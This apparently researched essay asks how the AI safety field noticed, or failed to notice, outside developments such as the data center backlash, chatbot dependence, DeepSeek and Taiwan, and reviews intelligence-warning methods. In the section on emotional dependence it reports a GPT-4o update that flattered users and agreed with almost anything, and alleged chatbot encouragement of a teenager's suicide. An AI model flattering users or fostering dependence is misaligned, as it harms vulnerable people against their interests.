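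The essay is also evidence that people in the field were beginning to notice outside developments. About seven months before the midterms, it named data centers as part of a populist backlash. It also reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long treated public persuasion as a distraction, had taken it up and had hosted Sanders at its offices in February.

The industry and the political establishment were no quicker to notice the opposition to data centers. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (August 2026) described both as "flat-footed", with each side looking for somebody to blame. On July 15, Trump praised data centers as "cash cows" for Republican states. A month later, the Republican Senate campaign committee warned in a memo that they were hurting its candidate in Ohio more than anything else, according to McDowell News' *Data center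 politics*. The companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers had far more reason than a safety nonprofit to know how nearby residents felt.

Local bans have delayed little capacity so far, but opposition also takes other forms. Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 48 projects worth $156 billion that local opponents blocked or delayed in 2025, and a record 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. Georgia's November 2026 election may matter more in the long run. Democrats won a third seat on the state's utility commission and now control the commission, which regulates electricity rates in one of the main centers of data center construction.

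AI safety organizations noticed the revolt late, as did others. A venture capital firm that has been right about as often as it has been wrong noticed it sooner.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

People have grown attached to chatbots for as long as chatbots have existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first well-known one at MIT in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted Replika, an AI companion app, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people.

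The commercial signs were just as public. In his 2021 story *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo predicted that people would pay for chatbots because they were fun. The day after he posted it, he added a note that he had just learned of an existing Chinese market with 10 million active users and annual sales of $420 million. His forecast was right, but he could have reached it more easily by looking up the sales figures.

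Safety teams at AI companies had described the danger in some detail. In April 2024, Google DeepMind researchers and outside colleagues published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which discussed how users might trust and depend on an assistant that seems human. In August 2024, OpenAI's safety report on its model GPT-4o had a section on emotional reliance. Testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together", and OpenAI said the subject needed more study.

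Two months later, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained that some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but that ordinary users had seemed to like it and none of the company's pre-launch tests checked for flattery.

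In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Lawmakers moved quickly by the standards of AI policy. California passed a law in October 2025 that requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. A New York law on artificial companions took effect in November. OpenAI added parental controls, and Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Grieving parents, lawyers and state legislators brought about these rules, which reached more users than most of what the AI safety field had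 proposed for catastrophic risks.

Much of the field had a principled reason to leave the subject to others, since a lonely person talking to a chatbot all night does not make human extinction more likely. But the subject is connected to alignment, because a model that learns to please its users against their interests has learned the wrong goal, and millions of people used such a model. In Collier's interview, Kokotajlo says someone at OpenAI told him the product teams were basically training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them better subscriptions. This is hearsay, but it describes the kind of commercial incentive that a laboratory test of one model would not reveal.

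In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models, 14 months after writing about the problem. Company safety teams saw the danger, but their companies did not act on it until after people had been harmed.

### DeepSeek, chip exports and Taiwan

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that rivaled OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, because investors now thought good AI might need far fewer chips than they had expected.

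People who followed the models were less surprised than the investors. In October 2024, the *State of AI Report* predicted that an open alternative to o1 would beat it on a range of reasoning tests within a year. Mowshowitz later called this an easy prediction. He had written at length about DeepSeek's previous model, V3, on December 31, three weeks before R1 appeared. Both he and Benaich considered the panic an overreaction. The widely quoted training cost of about $5 million left out most of DeepSeek's spending. Cheaper training also led companies to train more, so they bought more chips.

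R1 changed the field's circumstances. Chinese models became the usual choice for developers who wanted models they could modify. By October 2025, 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were based on Alibaba's Qwen. A safety rule that binds only American companies now covers a smaller share of the models people use.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story predicted American limits on selling advanced chips to China, although it placed them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten notes. "AI 2027", which he wrote with colleagues, was less accurate about what came next. In it, the limits stay in place and leave China short of computing power. But in December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much better chip than China had been allowed to buy, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the proceeds. Forecasters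 who see computing power as the key to world power may find it hard to imagine a president treating advanced chips as an ordinary export.

A war over Taiwan would have a much larger effect, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. A LessWrong post of January 2026, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, argues that forecasters had been treating such a war as a consequence of AI. In "AI 2027", China considers invading because it is falling behind in computing power. In another scenario, China blockades the island as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. But China's leaders have wanted Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and they have been building landing barges and rehearsing with civilian ferries.

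The post quotes odds from Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money. Traders there gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. By those odds, if 2027 ends without an invasion, the chance of one in the next two years is still about 19% (the 15 points between the two figures, divided by the remaining 78%). The post's author, who is not an expert on China, thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it.

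Odds of that size would matter to any forecast of advanced AI. Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2030 if there is no war, and thinks war is equally likely whether or not AI is advancing fast. If any invasion before 2030 would delay advanced AI past that date, the overall chance falls to 0.5 × 0.63, or about 32%. The true figure would lie between 32% and 50%, because an invasion might come after advanced AI arrived, or might do less damage to the chip supply. The post cites widely differing estimates of that damage. In one, other chipmakers catch up with TSMC in 20 months. In another, world chip production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

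The post's author objected only to forecasters who leave out war without saying so. The AI Futures Project's overall forecasts, which were supposed to take everything into account, did not mention the possibility of war. Since August 2026, the project has at least stated that its published dates assume no government slows AI down.

Other people on the same forums had raised the matter before, and the January post links to two of them. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines a Chinese victory combined with economic warfare that bursts America's AI bubble, joining the risks of war and bad financing. The barges are visible from space, and the rest didn't require secret information either.

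The AI safety field foresaw DeepSeek and the first export controls. China had not invaded Taiwan by early December 2026, so nobody had failed to predict a war, but forecasters can be unprepared for a war even if it never happens. The field had recognized the risk of an invasion but had mostly not acted on it, even by including a numerical estimate of it in its own forecasts.

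## The limits of warning and the case for a narrow field

The protests over data centers, the sales figures for chatbots and the Chinese landing barges were all public knowledge before they had much effect on AI. Picking out developments because they turned out to matter, and then finding early signs of each, makes warning look easier than it was, because hardly anybody counts the protests that fizzled out. These examples are therefore weak evidence that the AI safety field should simply have watched more.

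### Hindsight

Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, two psychologists asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterward they asked the same people to recall their answers. Bernstein (2016) recounts in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* that participants who had thought the meeting unlikely remembered thinking it likely.

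In another early experiment, described in the online essay *Hindsight bias*, students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Researchers told each of four groups that a different outcome had happened, then asked what they would have predicted without knowing it. Each group tended to think it would have expected the outcome it was given.

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. FORRT's replication page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of the Gurkha experiment, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Both failed studies also examined symptoms of depression and may not be fully independent of each other. So hindsight bias is a reason to discount claims that a sign was obvious, but not to dismiss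 them all.

One check is to ask what else looked important at the time. In autumn 2025, someone collecting signs of change in AI would have found the vote in Tucson and the election in Georgia. They would also have found plenty of evidence that an investment bubble was about to burst and that AI was stalling, since OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August. Progress sped up in 2026 and the financing held, at least until early December. That person could not have told from the stories alone which one would last.

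Roese and Vohs (2012) report in *Hindsight Bias* that the bias shrinks when people consider other explanations for an outcome. Georgia's voters may have been angry about their power bills and given little thought to AI. An analyst who treated that election as a local dispute over prices would have made a reasonable mistake about 2026.

### Unusual messages in 45,000 cables

A fairer test of warning signs has to include years without a crisis. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) attempted such a test in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, using declassified State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, about 14,200 on Afghanistan and 31,300 on Iran. The period ends with the fall of the Shah and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which many people call intelligence failures. Neither country had such a crisis in the mid-1970s, and analysts were right not to predict one.

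A language model converted each cable into 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings got similar numbers. Kern and colleagues then ran two tests. In the first, they looked for signals in Wohlstetter's sense. A program took 90 days of cables at a time, grouped the similar ones, and marked any that fitted no group. Because the result depends on how strict the program is, they tried nine settings and kept only the cables marked in at least three.

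The second test looked for "dots" that an analyst might have connected. It searched for abrupt changes in the average of the numbers for each 30-day period, or in how widely the cables were spread around that average.

Unusual cables were no more common before the crises than in the quiet years, and they were slightly more common in the first half of the period. One marked cable from 1978 passed on a report that Khomeini was acquiring arms from Libya, which looks ominous now. But marked cables from 1973 and 1976 described student protests and labor unrest in Iran that led to nothing. Many of the unusual Afghan cables from 1979 expressed optimism about Soviet restraint and would have misled an analyst who noticed them.

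The second test gave slightly more support to the idea that signs build up. Abrupt changes became more frequent as the crises approached, especially in the Afghan cables, but they were not exceptionally large compared with earlier ones. Kern and colleagues conclude that analysts faced a steady flow of ambiguous reports, with no sudden burst of clear warnings at the end.

Looking for odd events may not help anyone notice outside developments. If odd events are as common in quiet years as before revolutions, seeing one should not change anyone's estimate of how likely a revolution is.

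The tests can miss a great deal, though. They measure whether a cable is unusual, not whether it is important, and one of the strongest results was about the trade in dried apricots. In the first test, if ten cables in one month describe riots, the program may group them because they are similar and mark none of them, so it could find fewer signals as the evidence gets stronger.

The cables also contain only what diplomats chose to report, and the embassy in Tehran had little contact with the clergy before 1978, so a sermon that no American heard could not affect the numbers. Kern and colleagues have evidence of what was in one government's cables rather than of what was happening in Iran. They studied only two countries, and they ran no formal significance tests because nobody can identify the day when success became failure.

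Soviet leaders decided to invade Afghanistan only in December 1979, the same month they invaded. Before then, analysts could find signs that an invasion was possible, but not that they had chosen to invade. President Trump's change of tone on AI in autumn 2026 may have been similar, since there was probably no decision to discover a year earlier. The revolt against data centers grew publicly over many months, so watching had a much better chance of detecting it early.

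### Remedies that cause the opposite mistake

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts (1978) argued that no reorganization can prevent strategic intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often reject correct estimates. He thought most proposed remedies either took more time than leaders had or caused new problems while solving old ones.

His notes give an example from the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when American decision makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to considered analysis. In October 1973, officials had mostly made the opposite mistake, ignoring fresh warnings that contradicted the finished analysis. A rule of trusting the analysts would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

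Reorganizing may not help much either. After the Yom Kippur War, a scholar proposed six reforms for Israeli intelligence, including a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central unit to evaluate evidence. Betts noted an American counterpart for each of the six, yet the United States had also failed to anticipate the war.

When equally skilled and well-informed advocates argue every side, the wrong arguments get stronger along with the right ones, and a leader who is not an expert has trouble choosing between them. For example, an AI safety director would have trouble deciding whom to believe if an economist and an engineer disagreed about the supply of electricity.

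Betts shows that some failures will always happen, but this does not mean their number is fixed. Hospitals will always lose some patients, but some hospitals lose fewer than others. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* partly answers him by arguing that intelligence agencies do better when they assess uncertainty than when they try to eliminate it. An organization that puts the chance of a Taiwan war at 20% can plan for one without pretending to know whether it will happen.

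The historical record may also look worse than it is to someone who has read only about failures of warning, such as Pearl Harbor, Tehran and the Yom Kippur War. Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings often go unnoticed because one can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster.

### Twenty-one alerts, fewer than two of them real

Betts also quotes a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues came to him with predictions of war, and he told them there would be none. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. His forecasts were right in almost every year, but they would have been no use in 1914 or 1939, when war broke out.

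When important developments are rare, even an accurate reviewer can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a reviewer for an AI safety organization looks at 200 outside developments in a year, of which 2 will really matter. The reviewer catches 80% of the important ones and wrongly flags 10% of the other 198. On average, that gives 1.6 correct alerts and 19.8 false ones. Only about 7.5% of the alerts are correct, although the reviewer judges about 90% of all the developments correctly.

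In general, if a share *b* of developments matter, the reviewer catches a share *s* of those, and a share *f* of the rest are flagged by mistake, then:

share of alerts that are real = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Since *b* is so small here, nearly everything depends on *f*. The table shows what happens when the reviewer improves in different ways.

| Important ones caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
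|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 1.6 | 19.8 | 7.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 2.0 | 19.8 | 9.2% |
| 80% | 2% | 1.6 | 4.0 | 29% |
| 50% | 2% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 20% |

A reviewer who never misses anything is hardly more useful than the first one, because they still raise the false alerts. One who flags only 2% of the unimportant developments is far easier to listen to. But people usually flag less by becoming stricter, which also makes them miss more, as in the last row. Kern and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they decided how strict to make their program.

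Whether 21 alerts are too many depends on the cost of investigating them and the losses that doing so could prevent. An inquiry is worthwhile if it costs less than the pro­bability that the development matters multiplied by the loss the organization could avoid by knowing about it. If an inquiry takes an analyst two weeks and costs $10,000, and the development has a 7.5% chance of mattering, the avoidable loss must exceed about $133,000. The inquiry would therefore make sense for a funder about to spend $5 million on a campaign that the development could ruin, but not for a small nonprofit that would only reword a report.

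The loss from missing a warning includes only the harm that an organization could have avoided by heeding it. An AI safety organization that had foreseen the local bans on data centers could not have stopped them, but it could have corrected its forecasts of computing power and met the protesters earlier. Those benefits are worth something, but much less than the projects that the bans held up.

The rule doesn't help anyone choose what to investigate when the possible losses are very large. If the avoidable loss is $10 million, a $10,000 inquiry is worth making at any probability above 0.1%. All 200 developments meet that threshold before any screening, since each has a 1% chance of mattering. If the loss is $10 billion, one chance in a million is enough. People who think AI might cause human extinction would put the loss far higher, and then the rule would justify an inquiry into almost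 any story, however weak the evidence.

One problem with the $10,000 figure is that it ignores what else the analyst could have done in those two weeks, perhaps work that also makes a catastrophe less likely. If the inquiry and the other work would both help prevent the same disaster, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the comparison, and the better use of the time is whichever reduces the probability more. An alignment researcher with a promising experiment to run can reasonably conclude that it is the experiment.

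### What happens to people who cry wolf

False alarms can also make people stop listening. In May 1973, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, thought an attack was more likely than his intelligence officers did, and no attack came. According to a note in Betts's article, Elazar complained that after May he could no longer argue effectively against the officers. When he was right in October, he could not persuade his colleagues.

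Tornado warnings provide better data, because there are thousands of them and most are false (74% of American warnings in one five-year period). The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes research by the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter, who found that tornadoes kill and injure more people in places with more false alarms. A typical difference in false alarms between places (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%.

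A later survey points the other way. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) asked residents of the southeastern United States how they respond to warnings. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Deaths are stronger evidence than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that a regression does not capture. The effect probably exists in some settings but is not universal.

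AI safety organizations have already been accused of being wrong. After GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", according to the MIT Technology Review article *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Most of the people interviewed for the article had never based their case on AI arriving immediately, and AI progress soon exceeded Ajeya Cotra's forecasts. But these facts don't undo the damage of having sounded wrong for a few months while officials were making policy.

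Possible allies make similar complaints. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) accuses AI researchers of exaggerating the dangers in ways that promote their own products. The piece was published by Pull the Plug, a British campaign that itself warns about everyday harms from AI. If AI safety groups also began publicly warning about electricity, elections and Taiwan, and nine in ten warnings were false alarms, both audiences would have more to complain about.

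This is a good argument against publishing every alert but a weaker one against looking for warning signs, because an analyst who spends two weeks on a false lead and tells only a few colleagues loses that time but very little credibility.

### Leaving the rest to other experts

By the rough count for 2025, about 600 people did technical AI safety work full-time, including around 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. If some of the METR and Apollo staff stopped testing models for deception to read about electricity markets, few people could replace them. Energy economists will study those markets anyway, and do it better than AI safety researchers would.

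Amateurs are also likely to do the work badly, as the AI Futures Project's missed forecast about China suggests. If the field relies on people trained in machine learning to watch everything, they might make many mistakes with confidence.

This argument is strong, but economists and security analysts answer their own fields' questions. Someone who studies household power bills has no particular reason to work out how those bills might affect the growth of AI training, and someone who forecasts AI training may never see the study. The agencies that missed the September 11 plot had also divided their work sensibly. Somebody has to know both subjects well enough to see when one affects the other.

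This work would take one person roughly a working year. In the example above, 21 inquiries of two weeks each take about 43 weeks, and spending an hour screening each of the 200 developments adds another five. If each of the field's 110 or so organizations did this separately, it would take about a tenth of the field's staff. If one did it and shared the results, it would take about a thousandth. The division-of-labor argument therefore gives most organizations a good reason to stay narrow, but it hardly justifies having no one in the field do this work.

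Governance institutes are the obvious candidates. The same count found about 500 people in nontechnical work at 45 organizations, including 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI and 20 at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some institutes already cover a broad range of subjects. A staff member at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence estimated that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on governing advanced AI, while others studied ethics and the humanities.

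But most of the 45 do research, advocacy or governance. The count lists only one, Epoch AI, under forecasting, and even its study of the limits on training left out local opposition. Researchers at these organizations choose a question and spend months on it, which is a good way to understand developments that somebody has already noticed. Few of them have the job of checking each month for new ones.

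They do connect people across institutions. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, describes how the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning wrote a paper with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, then warned publicly that AI companies had often not put safeguards on models they used internally. This information is useful, and outsiders would have had trouble learning it alone. But the collaboration connects the field to AI companies, where its ties were already strongest.

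### MacAskill's broader agenda

In 2025 the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed a larger change in the online version of a memo he had written for a meeting of leaders in effective altruism. He argued that the movement should help society through the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any mental task as well as an expert. Some people thought the movement was fading now that AI safety had its own institutions, and others wanted it to return to global poverty and animal welfare.

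His list of neglected subjects includes people using AI to seize power, damage to democracy, AI persuasion, gradual disempowerment, the welfare of AI systems and the governance of space. He suggested that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on subjects outside its traditional causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He admitted that the new subjects had few organizations that could hire anyone.

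MacAskill also challenged the idea that technical researchers are the scarce resource. He wrote that some employers paid new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including company shares. Training programs were bringing in more of these researchers, while many of the other subjects had almost no entry routes for newcomers. If he is right, the next person to join the field may contribute more by doing non-technical work, even if the existing experts should stay where they are.

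A reader supported him with some arithmetic. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over, and, if it does not, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's value some other way. The chance of a very good outcome is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Solving either problem completely raises it to 10%. Halving both risks raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%.

The result depends on the size of each risk. MacAskill considered someone who sees a 90% risk of takeover but expects other problems to destroy only half of the remaining value. Eliminating takeover risk would then raise the expected value of the future from 5% of its potential to 50%, while halving both problems would raise it to about 41%. He still favored a mixture, since halving two risks is probably easier than eliminating one, but nobody knows how much work halving either would take.

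Other readers worried about who would do the new work. One thought the subjects were so new and offered so little feedback that an average newcomer might easily do nothing useful or even some harm. Another, who works on gradual disempowerment, would not want to double the number of people in the area if all the newcomers shared effective altruism's usual moral outlook. Adding subjects would not prevent correlated errors if the same community studied all of them.

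MacAskill's agenda would partly fix the narrow threat models by putting people to work on harms that don't require a hostile AI. It would do less to help organizations notice outside developments. Nearly everything on his list is a problem that advanced AI might cause, but a failed bond sale, a new utility commission or a blockade of Taiwan might change when advanced AI arrives and who controls it. An expert on space governance is no more likely than an interpretability researcher to foresee those events.

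He did note in passing that very few people were still trying to work out which new areas deserved attention, because nearly everyone was busy with the area they had already chosen. He also expected people to change their picture of the world too slowly as AI advanced. His list of subjects and the existing institutes would not be enough to solve either problem.

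## Methods for noticing outside developments and how well they work

After misjudging Iraq's weapons, American intelligence agencies made much more use of structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures that make analysts set out their reasoning where colleagues can check it. The agencies have done little to find out whether the techniques work. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes 2014 interviews with managers and analysts, none of whose agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. Many analysts also ignore the techniques. In a survey of 80 analysts at one agency, described in the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, one in three had never used them.

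Psychologists have tested several of these methods, with mixed results. A method can help with one of the five steps of warning and do nothing for the others, so an organization needs to know which step it is trying to improve.

### Checking assumptions and comparing explanations

A key assumptions check helps a group question what its members all believe. The members write down a judgment and list everything that must be true for it to hold. For each item, they ask how they know it and what would show it to be false. In 1978, the CIA's list would have included the belief that the Shah would use force if the protests became serious. An AI safety organization's list might include the belief that companies will be able to build the data centers they have announced.

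The assumptions check takes an afternoon and is probably worth the time, but Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence that individual techniques reduce the errors they target. People also tend to list the assumptions they already know they are making, though somebody from outside the group may notice others.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for interpreting evidence. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, draws a table with explanations as columns and evidence as rows, and marks whether each item fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help choose between them, so the analyst removes it. The analyst then picks the explanation with the least evidence against it, checks whether that choice depends on a few doubtful items, and lists future events that would support or undermine it. In October 1973, a table like this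 might have shown analysts that the evacuation of Soviet families was more informative than the troop movements, which fitted both an exercise and an attack.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day's training in the technique and were asked to use it. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man most likely belonged to. The analysts knew 12 facts about him, how common each was in every tribe, and each tribe's share of the population. The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

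In the ACH group, 36% of the analysts chose the Conda, compared with 33% of the untrained analysts and the 25% expected from guessing. The training changed how people worked. Nearly all of the ACH group identified all the relevant evidence, compared with about two-thirds of the untrained analysts, and 60% checked whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed, compared with 4%. But only 12% of the ACH group used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 52% of the untrained analysts.

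Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows that the 12 facts alone pointed to the Acanda about as strongly as to the Conda. The Conda were the better answer because they made up 30% of the population and the Acanda only 5%. ACH has no step for taking such base rates into account. This is a serious gap for anyone watching outside developments, because most of them come to nothing, so even a careful reviewer will raise mostly false alarms.

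The ACH group was also less consistent. Only 16 of its 25 members reached the conclusion their own tables supported, compared with all 16 of the untrained analysts whose consistency Dhami and colleagues could check. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. But Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that the ACH group's probability estimates were less coherent and marginally less accurate.

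The dissertation is more favorable to ACH. Its review of earlier research found moderate to strong evidence for the technique, but weighing evidence seemed to matter more than ACH's central step, looking for evidence against a hypothesis. A sensible compromise is to use the table to discard evidence that fits every explanation, then start from a base rate and adjust it for the remaining evidence.

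### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Many organizations try to catch shared assumptions by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that someone playing this role could do it as well as someone who really disagreed. Nemeth describes two experiments on the question in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

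In one experiment, people in groups of four decided how much compensation to award for an injury. They communicated by computer, so the experimenters could script everything each participant read from the others. Some participants read arguments from a group member who they were told sincerely favored a much higher award. Others read the same arguments from a member who they were told was playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Afterward, participants who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly listed more reasons for what they already believed.

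Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew agreed with the assigned position, one they knew disagreed with it, and one whose view they didn't know. People who heard the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones. The advocate known to agree with the position was no more useful than the other two, despite believing the argument and using the same words as the sincere dissenter. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a role because they cannot persuade that person to change sides.

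Other research is more favorable to assigned critics. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* summarizes earlier studies in which groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that relied on experts without any conflict. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which devil's advocacy led to better decisions than free discussion, but also to more personal conflict. These results are compatible with Nemeth's if an assigned critic is better than none and a sincere one is better still. The studies also differ in that Nemeth and colleagues measured thoughts and ideas, while the hidden-profiles experiment measured decision quality, which is closer to what a warning has to improve.

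The Catholic Church created the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who sincerely believed she was a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard him out and decided his argument was irrelevant.

AI safety has plenty of sincere critics, including Andrew Critch, who criticizes its neglect of power, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticize its views on the speed of change. Asking one of them to read a plan would probably help more than asking a colleague to imitate them.

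### Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit

Israeli military intelligence has had a permanent unit of critics since the Yom Kippur War. The unit was supposed to question shared assumptions and bring leaders dissenting views they might otherwise never hear. American agencies tried to start a devil's advocacy program after the same war, an effort that Marchio (2023) describes in *Analytical Tradecraft* as largely unknown.

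INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a January 2024 review of a book about the unit, describes the unit's ups and downs over five decades. The unit had the most influence when the head of military intelligence trusted its chief. Criticizing analysts could sour the unit's relations with them, which made it harder for the unit to stay involved in their discussions. Similar efforts in the Mossad and Shin Bet had little success. David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who wrote the book, think the unit should be judged by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, and not by whether it is right. A unit that always argues against the prevailing estimate will be wrong in most years even if it is useful.

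By September 2023 the IDF's devil's advocate unit had shrunk to a handful of people, according to The Cipher Brief. Its chief still correctly warned four times in the weeks before October 7 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, as The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports, citing Israel's Channel 12. He sent written notes to senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26, and made the case in person at two intelligence meetings. He thought Hamas wanted to respond to Israel's improving relations with Saudi Arabia and to signs of recovery in the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival.

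The unit therefore questioned the right assumption and warned the right people, but they did not act. One correct warning is not enough to judge the unit's accuracy, which would also require counting the wars it predicted that never happened. But the case shows that leaders can easily ignore even a critic who has access to them. An organization that appoints such a critic could require its director to answer each warning in writing and say what evidence would change the answer.

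### Indicator lists

An indicator is an observable event, chosen in advance, that would make a stated scenario more likely if it happened. A list of indicators helps people know what to look for. It can also help them act, provided they have already agreed what they will do differently if each event happens.

Israel's Southern Command had a list of indicators of a raid by Hamas's elite fighters. The most important was that the fighters' phones would go silent, because the officers expected them to approach the border through tunnels. *The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2024) reports that at about three in the morning on October 7, the head of the command received the reassuring news that the phones were still active. The rank-and-file fighters did not yet know there would be an attack. They got their orders at about four, at prayers in the mosques, and then crossed the border above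 ground, carrying phones.

The active phones were evidence against a raid through the tunnels, but they could not rule out other kinds of raid. Suppose an officer puts the chance of a raid that night at 10%, and thinks the phones would stay active in only one of every ten tunnel raids. If every raid would use the tunnels, active phones reduce the chance to about 1%. If half of raids would come above ground, and the phones would stay active during those, the chance falls only to about 6%. That might be high enough to justify waking the soldiers on the border.

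A list should therefore include signs of several ways the same event could happen, and preferably one sign that would appear in all of them. The officers also knew about the activated SIM cards, which did not fit the list's description of a raid. The command's intelligence officer told his superior that Hamas seemed more alert but that he didn't understand why. The officers should have treated a sign they couldn't explain as a reason to doubt the list.

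AI companies' safety frameworks are indicator lists too, though nearly all their thresholds concern what a model can do. The AI Futures Project's comparison of events with "AI 2027" also covers company valuations and revenue, but it does not specify how any organization should respond.

### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same questions, update them as news arrives, and receive scores once the answers are known. Scoring helps them interpret evidence because it makes it harder to forget a bad prediction or reinterpret a vague one.

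The best-known test was a forecasting competition that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2013. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on more than 2,000 people recruited to forecast 199 political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

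The Brier score measures accuracy by adding up the squared differences between the forecast probability and what happened for each possible outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

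| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, trained teams scored 28% lower than untrained people working alone. This is a large improvement from a short course and a website where people can share news. The superforecasters did much better, but Mellers and colleagues had picked them from the top 2% of the previous year, so their scores reflect ability as well as the benefit of working together.

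This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the other methods, but it covers only questions that somebody had thought to ask, which stayed open for about three months on average. People in AI safety have used scored forecasts more than any other method here, in AI Digest's surveys and the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. These forecasts revealed errors about revenue and public concern but did not lead people to look at data centers.

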